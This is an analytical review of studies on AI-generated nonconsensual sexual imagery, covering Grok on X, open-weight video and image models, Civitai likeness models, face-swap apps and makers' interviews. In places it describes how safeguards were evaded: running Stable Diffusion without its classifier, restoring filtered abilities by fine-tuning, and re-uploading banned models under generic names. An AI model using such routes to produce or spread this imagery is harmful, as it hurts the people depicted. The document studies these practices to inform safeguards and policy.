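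Allowing adult content was a product decision. It makes nonconsensual sexual imagery harder to filter, though it doesn't have to lead to such imagery. A service that allows some nudity has to detect it and also recognise when the person is real, whereas a service that bans all nudity can block any picture in which it detects nudity.

Publishing the results automatically was another decision. Fontana and colleagues point out that people who made and spread this imagery used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. On X, they could do all of this with a single reply, often directly beneath the victim's own post. Every picture the filters missed was therefore published immediately, where the victim and her followers could see it.

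X could have shown edited photographs only to the user who requested them. This would have required no classifier and added a step before the images could be posted, though users could still have made and posted them. It might also have made the feature less popular. On 6 January, X's head of product announced that the platform had just recorded its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images.

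## Use of open-weight models, measured and described by users

X could restrict Grok within days because every request went through computers the company controlled. Nobody can do that for a model people have already downloaded. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 in August 2022, it included a licence, a user agreement and a classifier to block sexual pictures. Users could run the generator without the classifier, as they can with any separate filter that comes with a downloaded model.

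*Video Deepfake Abuse*, by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, contrasts this release with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a closed-weight generator from April 2022. OpenAI had filtered the training data and checked prompts and pictures. Researchers later got some sexual pictures past these checks, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual pictures of particular people on a large scale.

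People with no technical skill can get nonconsensual sexual images without removing a model's filter themselves. Ding and colleagues trace how altered models reach them. Hobbyists fine-tune a released model and upload the result to a hosting site, and someone else builds an app or website around it. App stores, search engines and advertisements bring in users, and payment companies collect the money. In 2019, one undressing program already had more than 95,000 active users.

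Some altered models also reach users through other software. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied image models whose makers advertised them for purposes, mostly sexual, that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. They found 1,102 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used such models, and two companies that let other programs send requests to 3,930 of the models.

### Ten video models

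Kamachee and colleagues chose ten families of open-weight video models that each had over 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They searched for the models' names in three general and three sexual Reddit communities, on Civitai, and on an archive of Civitai's models. For each model, they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the other results. A ratio above 1 means that the model features more heavily in sexual content than elsewhere. The paper singles out four models:

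| | Reddit posts | Model variants | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Only Wan is above 1 on all three measures. The evidence that a few models dominate is stronger. Wan and Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 86% of the results in the sexual Reddit communities, and Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai. But Wan also accounted for 91% of Civitai's other videos, so its general popularity explains nearly all of the 94%.

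These are counts of search results, and a short search term like "Wan" can match unrelated posts. The researchers counted all sexual content because looking specifically for nonconsensual imagery would have been legally and ethically risky. In November 2025, they applied the Reddit method to Grok's video generator and found a ratio of only 0.58. The surge of sexualised images on X began a month later, so a low ratio gives little assurance about how people will use a product in future.

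The ten developers disclosed very little about safeguards. Five had licences that forbid nonconsensual intimate imagery. Alibaba's report on Wan had one sentence about filtering sexual material from the training data, and the report on Cosmos had a paragraph about red-teaming for sexual content and CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers, and only CogVideoX's developer replied. It said it had filtered its data and tested for sexual content, but didn't explain how.

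According to the paper's revised version, none of the ten mentions safety fine-tuning, concept removal, a staged release or any test of a fine-tuned model. The researchers read only English documents, and developers may do work they don't report. Still, much of the misuse involves fine-tuned variants, so testing only the original model misses the version that people are likely to misuse.

Wan's popularity for making sexual videos seems to weaken the case for data filtering, since Alibaba said it had filtered the training data. The filter may have missed a lot, or users may have restored the ability by fine-tuning, but Alibaba published too little to tell which.

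### Stable Diffusion with and without filtered data

Stable Diffusion, whose developer filtered the training data for 2.x but not for 1.x, provides a more encouraging case. Kamachee and colleagues compared how Civitai's users took to each version, and to the later SDXL:

| | 1.x (2022) | 2.x (from November 2022) | SDXL (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content filtered from training data | No | Yes | Not disclosed |
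| Results for three sexual search terms | Over 179,000 | 128 | Over 300,000 |
| Variants tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual variants per other variant | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other variants, calculated from the two rows above | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |

The difference in search results is very large, and probably understated, because Civitai stops counting at 100,000 results per term. But hardly anyone used 2.x for any purpose. It had 199 times fewer sexual variants than 1.x and 81 times fewer variants of other kinds. The ratio of sexual to other variants therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.49 to 0.20, so sexual variants went from a third of all variants to a sixth.

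The factor of 2.5 could understate the effect of filtering, because filtering may have caused some of 2.0's unpopularity. One Reddit user quoted in the paper said people abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't make sexual content. Another said it was also poor at celebrities and artists, so users had other reasons to avoid it. Filtering explains at most a factor of 2.5 if it caused none of the general drop in popularity, and could explain the full factor of 199 if it caused the whole drop.

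The sexual share rose again with SDXL, which would strengthen the case that filtering lowers it if Stability AI had stopped filtering. Kamachee and colleagues think it had, but they infer this partly from the rise itself. The company didn't say what it did with the training data.

Even a large effect on 2.x wouldn't mean that people made fewer sexual pictures, since they could go on using 1.x. In the filtering experiments, brief fine-tuning restored most of what the filter had removed. The makers of the 186 sexual variants presumably did something similar, but most people didn't need to because they had an older model.

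### Models of particular people

Making nonconsensual sexual imagery also requires someone's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to reproduce identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. These models had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Making such a model could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

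The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with under 10,000 followers. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual pictures of real people, but many descriptions signalled that this was the purpose. Metadata can't show how many of the 15 million downloads led to sexual imagery.

Another survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), covered 221,304 items on Civitai, and 33,804 of them (15%) were flagged for a real person's likeness. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined all 4,847 public requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Nearly half explicitly sought sexual content, and the requests for deepfakes mostly targeted female celebrities. A shared model is most useful to strangers when its subject is famous, but an editor works on anyone's photograph,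 and the requests to the decoy editors on Hugging Face were mostly about people who weren't public figures.

### What happened after the bans

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people in May. It deleted at least 50,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had given uploaders a short warning period, and users used that time to organise an archive. By July, they had re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face under generic names, so that searching there for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them.

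About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on one site within two months. That share doesn't measure how much use the ban prevented. If archivists saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the files could account for most of the downloads. But newcomers now had to know about a separate index to find these models.

Wang and colleagues tracked the wider trade across eight hosting sites until May 2026. They found 23,947 models advertised for prohibited or restricted purposes, counting copies and versions separately. Hosting sites had mirrored 41% of them elsewhere, and 12% were still available through an archive after their original site banned them. Many models appeared on that archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its policy.

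The 12% is a share of the models that Wang and colleagues could find, not a survival rate, which would have to be calculated from every banned model, including those that vanished. They also labelled only 935 models as likenesses of real people, far fewer than the earlier studies did. Civitai's ban may explain part of the difference. Their method may also explain part of it, because they searched for openly advertised purposes and would miss a file with a generic name.

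Some makers build models to order as a business. One such service, advertised through a group of 668 models across three sites, had completed 914 commissions. Removing a file from one site does little to stop these sellers because they can make another.

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A week later, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider dropped it. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

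They used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. They built a weighted combination of the same sites' sections for other kinds of pornography, whose activity had tracked the deepfake sections before the events, and projected it forward. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the projection on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

The study is good evidence that these sites didn't shrink, but weaker evidence about total activity, because it doesn't compare the gains on the three sites with the activity lost when the large site closed. On one site, the increase began before either event. Better AI tools could also have increased deepfake posts without affecting other pornography, and Civitai's ban came in the same weeks. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were removing images, so they were measuring the reaction to a new law before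 anyone visibly enforced it.

### Apps for people without technical skill

Face-swap apps, which are marketed as harmless entertainment, can also be used to put a classmate's face onto a nude body. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched Apple's and Google's app stores, found 420 apps and tested the 155 that let users supply both the face and the picture to put it on. They tested each app with four pairs of AI-generated pictures, covering men and women with light and dark skin, and did not try to get around any safeguards.

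| | Apple | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all four nude swaps | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Completed some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

This was an easy test to pass, because an app only had to detect a naked person in one uploaded picture. Google already required apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple had no equivalent rule, which may explain the gap between the stores.

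Among the 16 apps with partial protection, eight failed only on a person with dark skin and three only on a person with light skin. That fits the known bias in image classifiers, but with so few apps, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided towards dark skin about 11% of the time.

An app store couldn't have identified the unsafe apps from their descriptions or terms of service. None of the descriptions mentioned nudification, and neither an app's terms nor its popularity predicted whether it had a filter. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit material but still completed the swap.

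Daffalla and colleagues didn't identify which models the apps used, so some may not run on open-weight models. But of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on remote servers. The developers of those 81 apps, like developers of Hugging Face Spaces, could add a filter that users can't remove.

In October 2026, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported finding 135 apps that could undress someone or make sexual videos of them, using four accounts set up for a fictional 13-year-old boy. The watchdog group created two accounts with each company and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. It used AI-generated pictures of women to test the first 15 apps returned for each of its search terms. Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers say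 about their own apps.

The 135 apps had a combined 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. Those totals cover every use of the apps, including ordinary photo and video editing, so they are almost no help in estimating how many people used the apps to digitally undress someone.

Apple banned apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and tightened its rules on hidden features three days after the group asked it for comment. Google said it had restricted related searches and suspended apps that broke its rules. Removed apps still worked on the test phones, so removal mainly affects people who haven't installed them yet.

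### What 28 makers said

*Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026) is based on interviews, averaging 73 minutes, with 28 people who make sexual content with AI. Interviews can help explain why people make this content, which counts of files and apps can't. The participants included hobbyists, artists, sex workers, app builders and community moderators. Most came from online communities with rules against nonconsensual imagery.

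They described many motives besides sexual satisfaction. Some enjoyed the technical challenge or wanted to express themselves, some were exploring their gender or sexuality, and others wanted money, friends or a way to defy what they saw as corporate censorship. A disabled artist valued being able to work without relying on volunteers.

Of the 28 participants, eleven had coding experience, but only three had formal training in AI. Communities taught them what they didn't know. One moderator said that some members join knowing only that AI can make pornography, and want to learn how. Sixteen participants had assembled their own image-making systems, often by combining open-weight models with add-on files.

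Three people disclosed making nonconsensual sexual imagery, despite belonging to communities that forbade sharing it. One had grown bored with pornography and wanted something new, and also saw the work as a contribution to a community. Another took a paid commission to build a model of a stranger and never asked what the client did with it. The third, a professional red-teamer, posted such pictures publicly and claimed to be exposing unsafe models, though the posts contained little more than a model's name.

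Two others turned down paid requests, one of them for sexual pictures of the client's relative. A developer said that undressing was the feature users requested most, and had decided not to allow photo uploads. One moderator expanded a community's ban after an interview.

Three of the 28 participants (11%) reported doing this, but the share among all makers could differ widely because the sample was small and far from random. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval would run from 2% to 28%. Recruiting from communities that ban such imagery probably lowered the number, as did participants' reluctance to admit to abuse. Mink and colleagues also expect that they reached unusually dedicated makers.

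The sample is especially unhelpful for judging whether filters deter people, because everyone interviewed was an active maker. One participant became annoyed by ChatGPT's filters and went looking for communities that used AI without them. But the study could not have included people who gave up because of a filter, however many there were.

### Do safeguards matter once an unsafe model is public?

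Kamachee and colleagues discuss what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, according to which safeguards on new models inconvenience honest users without preventing misuse, because anyone a safer model refuses can use an older, unsafe one.

Like Qiwei and colleagues, they reply that friction reduces harm even when it can't stop everyone. They cite research on online piracy, in which legal sales rose 11% to 14% after links to pirated copies were removed. The comparison is loose, because a film fan can buy the same film legally, while someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no lawful substitute.

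The disagreement is about how many people switch tools. If a safeguard stops a share *f* of the people who would otherwise have abused a model, and a share *s* of those it stops find another tool, it prevents *f*(1 − *s*) of the abuse. With *f* at 90% and *s* at 70%, it prevents 27%. The cat-out-of-the-bag argument assumes that *s* is 100%, in which case the safeguard prevents none.

No study described here measured *s*, but several provide evidence about it. The re-uploaded models, the archive and the growth of deepfake activity on other sites suggest that committed users switch readily. Most of the makers Mink and colleagues interviewed could build their own tools, and the researchers expect removing nudification apps to be less effective against people with such skills.

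The history of Stable Diffusion 2.x supports both sides. Few people put sexual content back into the filtered model, which suggests that the effort required deters people. But they could avoid that effort because an unfiltered model was still available, which supports the argument that filtering a new model does little once an unfiltered one has been released.

That argument is weaker when the new model can do something the old ones couldn't. Unsafe image models had been public since 2022, yet the Internet Watch Foundation found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, as quoted by Kamachee and colleagues. Such a large percentage increase implies that it found very few in 2024. The older image models evidently hadn't met all the demand, so safeguards on the new video models could have made a difference.

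For a teenager with no technical skill, the availability of an easy app matters more than the safeguards on the safest new model. Of the face-swap apps tested, 70% accept a nude picture, so a teenager refused by one service may need only a few minutes and, in many apps, about five dollars to get the image from another. Making this harder requires action on the apps and app stores as well as the models.

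Researchers could use Apple's new rule to measure *s*. They could track how many iPhone users install or open such apps before and after Apple enforces the rule, and whether the same people turn to websites instead. Android users would be a useful comparison if Google didn't change its own enforcement at the same time.
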